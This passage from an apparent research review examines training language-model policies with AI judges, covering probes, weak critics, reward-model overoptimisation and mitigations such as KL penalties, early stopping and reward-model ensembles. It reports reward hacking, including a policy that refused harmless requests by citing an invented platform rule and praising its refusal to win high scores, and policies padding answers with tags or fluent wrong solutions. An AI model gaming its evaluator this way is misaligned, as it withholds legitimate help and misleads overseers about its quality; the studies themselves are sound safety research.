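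Imitation probably explains more of the gain. Before DPO, Tao and Li fine-tuned each policy on the answers its judge preferred, and almost any answer in the dataset was better than what the untrained policy wrote. Even the answers that people had rejected averaged 4.2, so a policy that started at 2.2 could improve a lot by copying the dataset, whichever answers the judge picked. More than two-thirds of the gain did not depend on the judge agreeing with people, so a better judge could have only a small advantage in this experiment.

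### A probe on a 1.7-billion-parameter model

Xie and colleagues compared small and large judges in reinforcement learning. They used GRPO to train Qwen3-4B-Base, a 4-billion-parameter model, on 1,600 science questions, each with its own rubric. The model wrote a group of four answers to each question. Only the judge differed between runs.

Their best judge used a *probe*, the small classifier mentioned earlier. It worked like this:

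1. A frozen Qwen3-1.7B model reads the question, the policy's answer and one criterion from the rubric.
2. The probe takes the model's hidden state at the last token. This is a long list of numbers that one of the model's layers computes from everything it has read.
3. The probe multiplies each number by a learned weight, adds up the results and a constant, and converts the total into a probability that the answer meets the criterion.
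4. The reward is the average of these probabilities over the whole rubric, weighted by the importance of each criterion.

With criteria weighted 5, 3 and 1 and probabilities of 0.9, 0.2 and 0.8, an answer would score (4.5 + 0.6 + 0.8)/9 = 0.66. Yes-or-no verdicts on the same criteria would give 6/9, and other answers in the group could easily get the same score, whereas exact ties are unlikely with probabilities.

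Xie and colleagues fitted the probe to 3,766 labels that GPT-4o produced by marking 500 answers, at a cost of about $2.43. They then used the probe throughout training without calling GPT-4o again.

The probe agreed with GPT-4o more often than the same model's written verdicts did, mainly because it made fewer false acceptances. On a fixed set of science answers, the 1.7-billion-parameter model's written verdicts wrongly accepted an answer in 33.7% of decisions and wrongly rejected one in 4.2%. The probe wrongly accepted an answer in 6.7% of decisions and wrongly rejected one in 9.0%. These figures and the published agreement scores imply that, measured against GPT-4o's labels, the written verdicts had a J below 0.1, close to guessing, while the probe's J was nearly 0.7.

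One question was how stars release energy. An answer gave only the fusion of hydrogen into helium, although a criterion also required it to explain that fusion turns mass into energy. The small model accepted this answer in its written verdict, while the probe classified it as failing. The model's hidden states evidently held information about whether the answer met the criterion, but the model didn't use it when writing the verdict. Comparing the probabilities of "Yes" and "No" as the next word worked little better than asking for the verdict.

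Training on GPT-4o's labels improved the written verdicts too. When Xie and colleagues fine-tuned the 1.7-billion-parameter model to write GPT-4o's verdicts, its accuracy on a set of general questions rose from 51.8% to 90.2%, slightly above the probe's 87.5%. On the science questions, its agreement with GPT-4o rose from 0.44 to 0.71, well below the probe's 0.84. The probe also used a cut-off tuned on separate data, whereas the comparison of "Yes" and "No" used a fixed one.

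After 800 training steps, GPT-4o graded each policy's answers to 100 reserved questions:

| Judge | Agreement with GPT-4o on fixed answers | Policy's final score | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | – | 0.232 | 0.170–0.301 |
| 0.6B, probe | 0.793 | 0.562 | 0.490–0.631 |
| 1.7B, probe | 0.835 | 0.643 | 0.573–0.708 |
| 4B, probe | 0.851 | 0.588 | 0.514–0.659 |
| 8B, probe | 0.864 | 0.506 | 0.432–0.575 |
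| 8B, written verdicts | 0.609 | 0.594 | 0.523–0.662 |

Training with the 1.7-billion-parameter probe produced a higher-scoring policy than training with the 8-billion-parameter judge, which wrote out its verdicts. The larger judge also needed 10.7 times as much judging time (25.0 hours compared with 2.3). Total running time differed less, at 11.2 hours compared with 8.9, because judging ran in parallel and the rest of the training took just as long with either judge.

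The lead of 0.643 over 0.594 is uncertain because the intervals overlap and each judge had only one run. It also doesn't show a less accurate judge beating a more accurate one, because the smaller judge agreed with GPT-4o far more often. GPT-4o also graded the result, which gives a probe that imitates it an advantage over a judge that does not, and some of that advantage may reflect GPT-4o's own preferences.

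The improvement over the untrained policy is easier to believe. Members of the research team compared 100 pairs of answers without knowing which model wrote them, and preferred the trained policy 72 times and the untrained one 6 times. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level science questions with an answer key, accuracy rose from 33.5% to 38.8%. Xie and colleagues report no run with random or format-only rewards, so neither check shows how much of the gain came from the probe's judgements. The policy was a base model with no training as an assistant, so it may have improved partly by learning to finish an answer properly.

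### Why more accurate probes trained worse policies

Among probes with at least 1.7 billion parameters, larger ones agreed more closely with GPT-4o on fixed answers but trained worse policies. Xie and colleagues suggest that the larger probes' rewards were saturated. At the end of training, they examined eight groups of four answers for each of three judges. The 8-billion-parameter probe gave every answer a reward above 0.95, with an average of 1.000 and a typical standard deviation within a group of 0.0005. The 1.7-billion-parameter probe averaged 0.911, with a standard deviation of 0.032.

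GRPO divides by the standard deviation, so even tiny differences in score produce full-sized updates, and saturation alone doesn't explain the damage. The more likely cause is that these differences contain little information about quality, so the updates push the policy in nearly arbitrary directions.

The high rewards were also wrong. GPT-4o gave the policy trained with the 8-billion-parameter probe only 0.506 on the reserved questions, about half of what the probe gave its training answers. For the policy trained with the 1.7-billion-parameter probe, GPT-4o gave 0.643 and the probe gave 0.911. One answer from the 8-billion-parameter probe's policy contained repeated fragments of chat formatting, and GPT-4o gave it zero. The policy may therefore have learned to produce answers that the larger probe overrated, in which case saturation was partly a result of training rather than the cause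 of the poor result. Overfitting is another possible explanation for the saturation. Larger models have longer hidden states, so their probes must fit more weights to the same few thousand labels, which makes extreme probabilities more likely.

Eight groups per judge are too few to choose between these explanations, but they do show why choosing a judge by its accuracy on fixed answers, which come from other models or from the start of training, can lead to the wrong choice. Lee and colleagues found a milder case, in which a reward model for summaries that agreed with people on 77.9% of held-out pairs produced a worse policy than one that agreed on 74.2%.

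### Critiques instead of ratings

A weak model can also help a stronger one by criticising its answers without rating them. Jin, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Weak Critics Make Strong Learners*, argue that criticising is easier than rating. A critic can point out that a condition is missing or a step needs checking, and leave the rest to the stronger model. It doesn't have to know the right answer or decide whether the stronger model found it.

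The first experiments involved no training. A strong model answered a question, a weaker one criticised the answer, and the strong model revised it. On competition maths problems, Qwen3-1.7B solved only 40.0% by itself, but Qwen3-8B's accuracy rose from 71.7% to 75.0% after it received the smaller model's critiques, equivalent to two more problems out of 60. On IFEval, a test of following precise instructions, Phi-4-14B's accuracy rose from 61.6% to 72.1% with critiques from a 3.8-billion-parameter model.

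The comparison lacks an important control, in which the strong model revises its answer without a critique. Another test by Jin and colleagues suggests that revision itself accounts for much of the gain. They looked for critiques that had turned a right answer into a wrong one and reused them on other attempts. With 16 attempts at each IFEval problem, the strong model succeeded at least once on 77.8% of problems without revision, 90.8% with ordinary critiques and 88.0% with these bad ones. The bad critiques therefore produced nearly four-fifths of the gain that ordinary critiques did.

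To make the benefit permanent, the researchers trained the strong model to behave without a critique as it did with one. For each question, the model wrote eight answers, received a critique of each and revised them. The researchers kept the critiques that looked relevant and led to a correct revision. They then trained the model so that the probabilities it gave each next word without the critique in its prompt moved closer to those it gave with the critique.

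On IFEval, average accuracy rose from 61.6% to a peak of 68.7% and was still at that level at the last measurement. On 121 science questions, it rose from 38.2% to 42.7% after six passes through the training data, then fell to 39.3% after ten. The peaks somewhat overstate the gains because they were selected using the same test questions that measured them.

The critics were weaker than the policies, with 1.7 billion parameters against 4 billion for science and 3.8 billion against 14 billion for instructions. But the method discarded every critique that did not lead to a correct answer, so the supervision did not come from the weak critic alone. Training the policy on its own correct answers might also have helped, and without that comparison it is hard to tell how much the critic contributed. The method also turns critiques into training targets, so its results are little evidence of what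 happens when a policy is trained to maximise a weak judge's score.

### Judges larger than the policy

Training a small policy with a large judge, the opposite case, helps show how much the judge's ability matters. *RANGER* (Mikhaylov, Konoplev and colleagues, 2026) trained a small network to search knowledge graphs, which store facts as links between named things. This policy was not a language model and learned from scratch. It followed links through the graph to collect evidence for a fact. A language model then rated the evidence 1 if it established the fact, 0.5 if it was relevant but insufficient, and 0 otherwise.

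The usual alternative to a language-model judge is a program that rewards the policy for reaching the right destination. Such a program systematically rewards routes that reach the destination without supporting the claim. Suppose the policy must find evidence that G. H. Hardy was Srinivasa Ramanujan's academic adviser. A route through the Hardy–Ramanujan formula reaches Hardy, so the program gives it full marks, although studying the same formula does not show that Hardy advised Ramanujan. A language model can recognise that the evidence is inadequate.

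Mikhaylov and colleagues used the trained policies to find evidence for 150 questions from HotpotQA, which require combining several facts. Another language model wrote the answers, and a third, Mistral Medium 3, marked them against reference answers. The answers scored 0.697 with the policy trained using a 24-billion-parameter judge, 0.677 with the policy trained on the program's reward, and 0.673 with a search algorithm that involved no learning. The policy trained using an 8-billion-parameter judge scored below the search algorithm, while a 128-billion-parameter judge improved little on the 24-billion-parameter one.

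The 8-billion-parameter judge was the most lenient of the three and the 128-billion-parameter judge the strictest. Mikhaylov and colleagues think the smallest judge accepted more bad evidence and may have had weaknesses that the policy could exploit. Most attempts at this task fail. Even late in training, the 24-billion-parameter judge's average reward stayed below 0.2, partly because many of the facts had no other evidence in the graph. In Rad and colleagues' Python experiment, a strict judge worked better than a lenient one under these conditions.

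All three judges were far larger than the policy, and their input included the fact the evidence was meant to support. The 8-billion-parameter judge still failed, so a judge may not be good enough for a task even when it has many more parameters than the policy. The margins are small, though. The 24-billion-parameter judge beat the search algorithm by fewer than four questions out of 150.

*Calibrated Decision Rewards* gives a better measure of what a strong judge can achieve, because it includes both an answer key and random rewards. The policy was Qwen3-1.7B, and the judge, built by the company FuturixAI, had about 15 times as many parameters. Like the probe, the judge read its verdict from a hidden state, here as the probability that the final answer to a maths problem was correct. It did not see the answer key, although the researchers used 1,024 marked answers from other models to adjust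 its probabilities beforehand. After 100 steps, they tested each policy on MATH-500:

| Reward | Accuracy | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|
| None | 72.2% | – |
| Random | 72.8% | +0.65 |
| Large judge, next-word probabilities | 75.5% | +3.35 |
| Large judge, hidden state | 76.8% | +4.65 |
| Answer key | 76.9% | +4.75 |

Random rewards added almost nothing, so the judge's verdicts caused most of the gain. The judge's AUC on the policy's own answers was 0.956, far above the 0.702 of Wang's small judge. The policy trained with this judge matched the final performance of the one trained on the answer key.

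Reading the hidden state mattered less here than for Xie and colleagues' small model. The same large model's next-word probabilities had an AUC of 0.943, and the policy trained on them finished only 1.3 points behind the one trained on the hidden state, a difference that could be chance. In Xie and colleagues' tests on fixed answers, the advantage of hidden states also shrank as the judge grew. A large model's verdicts apparently reflect more of the information in its hidden state, so a probe has less to recover.

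Even this judge did less well on hard problems. When the policy trained only on 1,758 problems that it mostly failed, 50 steps of training raised its accuracy on MATH-500 to 74.1% with the judge's rewards and 75.3% with the answer key. The judge recognised 65% of right answers and accepted 9% to 10% of wrong ones, so its J was about 0.55. The 1.2-point difference is not statistically significant and comes from only one run per reward, but its direction fits the mathematical analysis.

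### Whether a stronger model supplied the gain

Developers often train an assistant first to imitate answers from a *teacher* model, and then on a *critic* model's ratings of the assistant's own answers. Sharma, Keh and colleagues noticed in *A Critical Evaluation of AI Feedback for Aligning Large Language Models* (2024) that popular open datasets used GPT-3.5 as the teacher and GPT-4 as the critic. The second step therefore introduced both a stronger model and a new method, and either could explain why the assistant improved.

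To separate the two, they trained several open models on the same set of user prompts. When GPT-3.5 wrote the answers used for fine-tuning, adding GPT-4's feedback often raised the win rate against an older model by more than 10 points. But fine-tuning on GPT-4's answers alone worked as well or better, and adding GPT-4's feedback after that helped very little. They found the same pattern with Claude in place of GPT-4.

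The test should have favoured AI feedback, because the critic also graded the final answers. Sharma and colleagues conclude that nearly all the apparent benefit of AI feedback came from using a teacher weaker than the critic. Their experiments mainly used DPO and covered general instructions, so the conclusion may not extend to problems where a policy can find solutions through repeated attempts.

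The other experiments vary in how exposed they are to this objection:

| Study | Judge compared with policy | Source of the judge's skill | Final grader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lee and colleagues, small judge | Same size; in dialogue, the same model | General training | Human raters |
| Tao and Li | 10 to 100 times smaller | Human preference labels | A large reward model and GPT-4 |
| Xie and colleagues, best probe | Less than half the size | GPT-4o's labels | GPT-4o, with smaller human and answer-key checks |
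| Jin and colleagues | Less than half the size | General training, with a correctness check on each revision | Answer keys and programs |
| Mikhaylov and colleagues | Far larger | General training, with the target fact in view | Mistral Medium 3, using reference answers |
| *Calibrated Decision Rewards* | 15 times larger | Training as a judge and 1,024 marked answers | Answer key |

Xie and colleagues' experiment is the most open to the objection that fine-tuning might have worked as well. Their judge was small, but it learned what to reward from GPT-4o. For a similar price, GPT-4o could have written several hundred model answers for the policy to imitate. The policy could also have imitated the reference answers that came with the science questions. If fine-tuning on either set had reached 0.643, the probe would have been an indirect way of passing on a stronger model's knowledge.

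In Tao and Li's experiment, the small judge conveyed preferences it had learned from human labels, and the policies had already learned much by imitating answers in the dataset. The experiment is therefore good evidence that a very small model can stand in for human annotators when it can learn from their labels, but weaker evidence about a judge that has to assess answers without those labels.

In Lee and colleagues' summary experiment, the policy also learned first from a weak teacher, in this case summaries written by Reddit users. Raters preferred the summaries from the policy trained with the large judge to the Reddit users' summaries 79% of the time. The starting model had plenty of room to improve, and better examples to imitate might have provided some of that improvement.

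The objection is weakest for the dialogue test, where the same model served as judge and starting policy. No stronger model supplied ratings or examples during that stage, and the policy still won 66% of human comparisons with its earlier version. The size of the real improvement is uncertain because there was no random-reward control or length-corrected figure. The judge was also no weaker than the policy at the start, and could have become weaker only as the policy improved.

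## Experiments that check the judge's score against a trusted measure

Most of the experiments with small judges graded the policy only after training, so they can't show whether its answers were better partway through. Other experiments score the policy at intervals with a trusted measure that isn't used in the reward, such as an answer key or a much stronger judge. If the judge's score keeps rising while the trusted score stalls or falls, the policy is probably exploiting the judge's errors.

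### A large reward model in place of human raters

Gao and colleagues established this design in 2022. Paying people to rate answers throughout training would have cost too much, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters, the *gold* model, instead. It picked the better answer in each of 100,000 pairs, and they used 90% of these choices to train *proxy* reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimised a policy against each proxy and tracked the policy's gold score.

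They optimised in two ways: by reinforcement learning, and by best-of-*n* sampling, which draws *n* answers from the unchanged policy and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. With both methods, the proxy score kept climbing while the gold score rose and then fell. For the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?", a 12-million-parameter proxy chose "A sponge" as the best of 10 answers, with a proxy score of 0.23 and a gold score of 0.48. The best of 100 was a sentence about tornadoes, with a proxy score of 0.90 and a gold score of −0.34. Single prompts don't always follow the average pattern. The best of 30,000 answers described a pothole and had a gold score of 0.55, higher than the sponge's, so the gold model is fallible too.

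To describe the average curves, Gao and colleagues measured distance as *d*, the square root of the KL divergence between the starting policy and the optimised one. With *R* as the gain in gold score, these formulas fitted well:

- best-of-*n* sampling: R = d(α − βd)
- reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d)

Here α sets the early gain and β sets how quickly further optimisation erodes it. The researchers found both formulas by trial and error, and the second breaks down near *d* = 0. But the best-of-*n* formula, chosen using data up to *n* = 1,000, correctly predicted the results up to *n* = 60,000.

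In the formula for reinforcement learning, the gold score peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1). A larger proxy has a lower β and almost the same α, so the policy can move further before the gold score falls, and the peak is higher. For example, if α is 1, lowering β from 0.5 to 0.4 moves the peak from a KL divergence of 7.4 nats to 20 nats and raises the gain there from 1.4 to 1.8. Training the proxy on more data also helped, but proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were barely better than chance, whatever their size.

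The proxy's errors can't make the gold score fall if they are independent and normally distributed, although heavy-tailed errors could. Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to answers unlike those the proxy was trained on. For instance, if longer answers were better in its training pairs, the proxy may keep rewarding length after it stops helping. They thought their policies were too weak to manipulate a reward model, and warned that the formulas might not hold for policies that could do so.

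Later experiments reproduced the rise and fall with open models. In *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024), the proxy had 1.3 billion parameters and the gold model had 6.7 billion. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement learning formula also fits methods such as DPO, using GPT-4's preferences as the trusted measure.

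### When the trusted judge is fooled too

Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, updated the design for judges that are language models. Their gold judge, the open model gpt-oss-120b, has about 120 billion parameters and scored answers from 0 to 9. The researchers used its scores to train Qwen3 models with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters as judges. Some of these judges gave a score immediately, while others first wrote out their reasoning, which they had learned to do partly by imitating the gold judge. The researchers then trained three policies, with 4 to 8 billion parameters, using GRPO for up to 1,200 steps.

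With judges that did not reason, the results resembled those of Gao and colleagues. Most policies eventually earned close to the maximum of 9 from the judge that trained them, while their scores from the gold judge rose and then fell. A larger judge produced a higher peak and delayed the fall, but even the 14-billion-parameter judge did not prevent it.

With reasoning judges of 4 and 8 billion parameters, the policies' gold scores rose slowly for the first 700 to 1,000 steps and then much faster. Judged by these scores, the small judges appear very successful.

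The researchers read 100 answers from a policy they had trained from Llama-3.1-8B with the 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge. The policy consistently refused harmless requests, cited an invented rule that forbade them, and praised its own refusal. When asked for an essay on habits that lead to success, it replied that platform policy did not allow it to write essays. The gold judge gave such answers high scores, even though it was instructed to mark down answers crafted to win a high score. Several further changes to its instructions didn't help.

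The trick also worked on a public benchmark, Arena-Hard-V2, where GPT-4.1 judged the model's answers against those of a baseline model. The Llama policy scored 89.6% on creative writing, close to the 92.4% of o3, a far more capable OpenAI model from 2025. A second Llama policy, trained with a judge that compared pairs of answers, used a related set of tricks to score 90.8% on creative writing and 86.2% on hard prompts. The small judges may have learned the gold judge's weaknesses by imitating its reasoning, but this can't fully explain the result, because GPT-4.1 had no part in the training.

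A stronger judge is therefore a trusted measure only until the policy produces answers that the stronger judge also scores too highly. This can happen even if the policy is never trained on the stronger judge's scores, because training on the weaker judge's scores can exploit a weakness that both judges share.

The experiment also shows that a judge's accuracy on a fixed set of answers can be a poor predictor of what happens in training. The table gives each judge's agreement with the gold judge, on a scale where 100 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance.

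| Judge | Agreement with gold judge | Policies' gold scores in training |
|---|---|---|
| 14B, no reasoning, with rubrics written by the gold judge | 89.7 | Fell |
| 8B, reasoning learned from the gold judge | 89.3 | Rose very high |
| 14B, no reasoning | 87.8 | Fell |
| 8B, reasoning learned by reinforcement alone | 86.0 | Fell |
| 4B, reasoning learned from the gold judge | 85.9 | Rose very high |

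The judge with the highest agreement failed, while the judge with the lowest agreement in the table produced policies with very high gold scores. Inspection showed that deceptive answers can earn such scores, so even the apparent successes are weak evidence of real quality.

### Judges that accept more answers without more right ones

Maths problems avoid this difficulty because persuasive wording doesn't affect whether an answer matches the answer key. Wang trained policies with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters on GSM8K, a collection of school maths problems, and tested them at intervals on 200 problems kept out of training. The experiments covered 12 pairs of policy and judge, with two to four runs per pair, and most runs lasted 150 to 250 steps. The judges had no access to the answer key, and training used no KL penalty.

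In every pair where Wang recorded it, the judge accepted more and more of the policy's answers to the held-out problems. But no pair's average accuracy on those problems ever rose by more than 4 points, which is about the size of the sampling error. These are the results for the judges from the Qwen2.5 family:

| Judge | Policy | Judge's AUC at the start | Wrong answers accepted, start → late in training | Held-out accuracy, start → step 150 |
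|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | 0.5B | 0.740 | 45% → 99% | 33% → 9% |
| 3B | 0.5B | 0.844 | 27% → 86% | 33% → 25% |
| 7B | 0.5B | 0.885 | 16% → 47% | 33% → 33% |
| 1.5B | 1.5B | 0.677 | 56% → 98% | 61% → 43% |
| 3B | 1.5B | 0.808 | 36% → 78% | 61% → 59% |
| 7B | 1.5B | 0.873 | 22% → 54% | 61% → 61% |

In the first row, Youden's J collapsed during training. Wang set the judge's acceptance threshold so that it initially accepted 80% of right answers. It also accepted 44.9% of wrong ones, so J was 0.80 − 0.449, or about 0.35. Many judges that should be useful according to the theory of random errors have a similar J. Late in training, the judge accepted 99% of wrong answers at the same threshold, so J was at most 0.01 even if it accepted every right answer.

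This policy's accuracy fell by 24 points, although a J of zero should only have stopped it from improving. The drop probably occurred because the reward was the judge's graded score rather than an accept-or-reject verdict. Even when nearly every answer clears the threshold, the judge can still score wrong answers higher than right ones.

To check whether the judges' ratings caused the poor results, Wang repeated the training with the answer key as the reward. The 1.5-billion-parameter policy gained 5.4 points on a larger set of 500 problems (95% interval 1.3 to 9.6), so the training method could improve this policy, although the judges' ratings did not. The smaller policy gained only 2.2 points (−1.5 to 5.9), so the judges may not be the reason it failed to improve with their ratings. The weaker judges probably did cause its large losses, since its accuracy barely changed with the answer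 key.

Even accuracy measured with an answer key can overstate improvement, depending on how the answers were generated. Accuracy on the answers that the policies wrote during training rose in 11 of the 12 pairs, in one case from 23% to 47%. Those answers were sampled with some randomness, whereas the held-out test used the answer produced by always taking the most probable next token. Wang compared the two kinds of answer after 50 steps in four of the pairs where accuracy had risen. For the larger policy with the 3-billion-parameter judge, accuracy rose by 23 points on randomly sampled answers but by only 3.5 points on most-probable ones, which could be chance. Training had mostly made the policy give its preferred answer more consistently. The same thing happened early in the runs with the answer key.

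Most of the wrong answers the judges accepted were fluent, ordinary-looking solutions. Wang examined 220 of them and found that the first mistake was a wrong plan in 127, an arithmetic slip in 54 and a misread quantity in 28.

### Does the judge's ability or its lead over the policy matter more?

Researchers disagree about what determines how fast a policy learns to fool its judge. Some attribute it to the gap in ability between the two models. For example, *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026), which trained one Gemini model with a weaker one as judge, says that hacking gets worse "precisely when the judge is weaker than the policy". Others think only the judge's own ability matters. In that case, a sufficiently good judge could serve for a whole series of policies, but if the gap matters, a developer has to upgrade the judge as the policy improves.

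Wang chose in advance two comparisons for which the accounts make different predictions. In the first, a 3-billion-parameter judge rated the 0.5-billion-parameter policy, and a 7-billion-parameter judge rated the 1.5-billion-parameter one. The smaller judge had 6.3 times as many parameters as its policy, and the larger judge had 4.9 times as many. On the gap account, the smaller judge's policy should have taken at least as long to fool it, but it did so 3.5 times sooner. In the second comparison, a 1.5-billion-parameter judge with 3.1 times as many parameters as its policy was fooled about 1.9 times sooner than a 3-billion-parameter judge with twice as many as its policy. In both comparisons, the judge with the higher AUC took longer to fool.

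Wang also measured the final *depth* of the hacking, which is the fraction of the distance from the judge's starting false-positive rate to 100% that the rate had covered by the end. A rate that rises from 45% to 99% has a depth of about 98%. Over the 12 pairs, depth had a rank correlation of −0.69 with the judge's starting AUC (95% interval −0.94 to −0.14), so policies tended to fool better judges less. The correlation between depth and the gap was −0.30, with an interval that includes zero.

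That seems to favour the judge account, but 12 pairs are too few to settle the question. The interval for the difference between the two correlations runs from −0.95 to 0.00, so Wang can't formally distinguish them. The two predictors also overlap heavily, because Wang calculated the gap by comparing the judge's AUC with the policy's accuracy, and there were only two policies. The pairs share judges and policies, which makes them less informative than 12 independent pairs. The evidence on speed is weaker still, because neither predictor's correlation with speed clearly differed from zero.

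A bigger problem is that the experiment barely tested the situation the gap account is about. In 11 pairs, the judge had at least as many parameters as the policy. The exception was the small Qwen3 judge that solved problems about as well as its policy. The policy fooled this judge no sooner than it fooled a judge of the policy's own size, at 18 steps compared with 17 by the more sensitive of Wang's two thresholds. But both judges ended up accepting nearly every wrong answer, so the smaller one could not have done noticeably worse.

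AUC doesn't fully measure judge ability either. A Llama judge with 3 billion parameters had almost the same AUC as the small Qwen3 judge on the same policy's answers, but it resisted longer and ended at a depth of 0.80 instead of 0.98. A judge's family can matter as much as its size. Among judges with 7 or 8 billion parameters rating the smaller policy, depth was 0.37 for Qwen2.5, 0.67 for Llama and 0.85 for OLMo.

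Gao and colleagues had earlier found some support for the judge account. They optimised two policies, with 1.2 and 6 billion parameters, against the same reward model. The larger policy gained less because it started from a higher level, but both peaked at almost the same KL divergence and had a similar gap between proxy and gold scores. Two policies are a small sample, though, and neither produced the kind of manipulative answers that appeared in 2026.

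The two accounts also conflict less than they seem to. Wang's judges had a lower AUC on the better policy's answers, so a fixed judge's AUC can fall as the policy improves. For a developer, the judge's AUC on the policy's current answers is more useful than the size of the judge or the policy.

### KL penalties

Developers can try to prevent reward hacking by limiting how far the policy moves, stopping training early, or combining several reward models. Each method requires choosing a setting, such as the strength of the penalty or when to stop, and researchers usually chose it in these experiments using a trusted measure. But developers often use a judge because they have no such measure.

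The evidence on KL penalties is mixed. When Gao and colleagues compared runs at the same KL divergence, those with a penalty had no better gold scores than those without. The penalty only made the policy settle earlier, much like stopping training early. Gao and colleagues caution that this result may depend heavily on other training settings. Liu and colleagues tried four penalty weights from 0.001 to 0.1 with their 14-billion-parameter non-reasoning judge, and the policy exploited the judge at every weight.

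Penalties did better in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026). A Qwen2.5 judge with 1.5 billion parameters was given the correct answers to GSM8K problems and scored the policy's answers from 1 to 5. Without a penalty, the policy learned to raise its scores by adding superfluous brackets and HTML tags, and its real accuracy peaked early. A KL penalty and gradient regularisation, which discourages large gradients during training, both prevented the worst of these problems. Gradient regularisation gave better final accuracy.

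The results might differ because the policies exploited their judges in different ways. A judge that can see the correct answer is hard to fool with a plausible wrong solution, so the policy had to write strange text, which a KL penalty discourages because the starting policy would rarely write it. Fluent wrong solutions like those in Wang's experiment are much closer to what a policy normally writes, so the penalty may discourage them less. No experiment has tested this explanation directly, and penalty weights aren't comparable between experiments that scale their rewards differently.

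A penalty can also do harm. A strong one keeps the policy's mix of right answers and wrong answers that the reward accepts close to the starting model's. According to *Wrong the Same Way* (2026), this helps only if training would otherwise make the mix worse. In one of the paper's settings, training was making the accepted wrong answers rarer, and raising the penalty weight to 0.3 cut accuracy from 97.8% to 82.1%.

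The right KL limit is hard to choose because it depends on the judge. In Wang's first comparison, the 3-billion-parameter judge was already accepting many more wrong answers at a KL divergence of 5 to 7 nats, while the 7-billion-parameter judge did so at 13 to 16. A limit of 10 nats would have been too loose for the smaller judge and possibly too strict for the larger one. The rewards alone would not have shown this difference, so detecting it required the answer key.

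Aouad and colleagues tested their rule, which ties the limit to the number of comparisons used to train the reward model, with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. They trained the proxies on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons and found the best gold score that selection could reach with each one. This score grew very slowly, in line with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons. For the smallest proxy, this formula explained 99.2% of the variation, compared with 57.1% for a straight line, but the plain logarithm explained almost as much, at 99.0%. The pattern held when noise changed about a third of the labels.

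The rule describes how the limit should grow as data accumulates, but the limit also depends on how relevant the comparisons are to each new prompt, which a developer can't easily know. The developer would therefore need a trusted measure at least once to find a starting point. The experiment only selected or reweighted answers from a fixed policy, so the rule remains untested in reinforcement learning, which trains the policy.

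### Early stopping

The simplest way to use a trusted measure is to stop training early. The developer scores the policy on the trusted measure at intervals, stops training when that score begins to fall, and keeps the version that scored highest.

Training curves alone can't show when to stop. *EvalStop* (2026), which studies platforms that run many training jobs, points out that the training loss never increases, whether the policy is improving or exploiting its reward. Its method stops a job when scores on held-out evaluations decline. In a workload designed so that reward hacking occurred in 60% of the jobs that used reinforcement learning from human feedback, evaluating after every 5% of training saved 24% of the planned computation, while evaluating after every 30% saved less than 1% because detection came too late. With realistic noise in the evaluations, more than 91% of the jobs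 it stopped were cases of reward hacking.

Noise is a more serious problem when gains are small. With 200 test problems, Wang's accuracy figures had a standard error of more than 3 points, about as large as the biggest average gain under any judge. A developer who picked the highest-scoring version from 20 or more evaluations could easily have picked one that scored well by chance. Early stopping would still have been valuable in that experiment, but mainly to avoid losses, because accuracy hardly peaked above its starting level.

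Some researchers look for warning signs that don't require a trusted measure. *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025) used a detector of reward hacking to decide when to stop training a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model. GPT-4 judged the resulting model better than those trained with either the ordinary reward model alone or a KL penalty. The gradient regularisation paper found that gradients grew when hacking began, which could also serve as a warning, though it cautions that this sign can mislead with some reward models. Before relying on any detector, a developer would want to check that it responds when quality really falls, which requires a trusted measure.

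Early stopping does not work at all if the policy has also learned to get undeservedly high scores on the trusted measure. In the experiment with reasoning judges, the gold score was still rising after 1,000 steps, so a developer relying on it would have continued training.

Instead of stopping, a developer could collect new labels on the policy's current answers, retrain the reward model and continue. Gao and colleagues used their formula to estimate the benefit. If the curve restarts with the same α and β for each new reward model, splitting a run of total distance *d* into *k* equal stages adds βd log k to the final gold score. With α = 1, β = 0.4 and *d* = 10, one long stage gains 0.8 and four shorter ones gain 6.3 in total, because each shorter stage stays on the steep early part of the curve. They did not test this calculation, and it can't hold for an unlimited number of stages. Retraining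 also requires new labels from the trusted source at every stage.

### Groups of reward models

If one reward model overrates an answer, others may not. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, trained five reward models on the same data with different random seeds and combined their scores in three ways. Suppose the five models give one answer scores of 9, 3, 3, 3 and 2, and give another answer scores of 4, 4, 4, 4 and 3.

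| Way of combining scores | First answer | Second answer |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 4.0 | 3.8 |
| Lowest score | 2.0 | 3.0 |
| Mean minus half the variance | 0.8 | 3.7 |

The mean ranks the first answer higher because one model gave it a very high score. The other two methods score answers more cautiously when the models disagree, so they rank the second answer higher.

Coste and colleagues followed Gao and colleagues' design, with a gold model of 7 billion parameters and a policy of 1.4 billion. In some experiments, they also mislabeled a quarter of the training pairs to imitate disagreement among human raters. With best-of-*n* sampling and reward models of 44 million parameters, the two cautious methods prevented any fall in the gold score. Final gold scores were about 30% higher than with single reward models, or about 75% higher when the labels were noisy. Averaging also prevented a fall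 when the labels were clean, but with noisy labels the gold score eventually fell.

In reinforcement learning, the cautious methods reduced the fall, and adding a KL penalty with a weight of 0.01 eliminated it without noticeably lowering the final score. With a single reward model, eliminating the fall took a weight of 0.2, which lowered the final score considerably. Four or five reward models seemed to be enough. *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* found that one model with three separate scoring heads, which needs less compute, did about as well as three complete models.

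Taking the lowest score requires no tuning. Subtracting the variance requires a weight, but most reasonable values worked. However, Coste and colleagues chose the KL weights that gave the best final gold score in their main comparison. A developer without a gold model would not have known that 0.01 was enough for a group and 0.2 was necessary for a single reward model.

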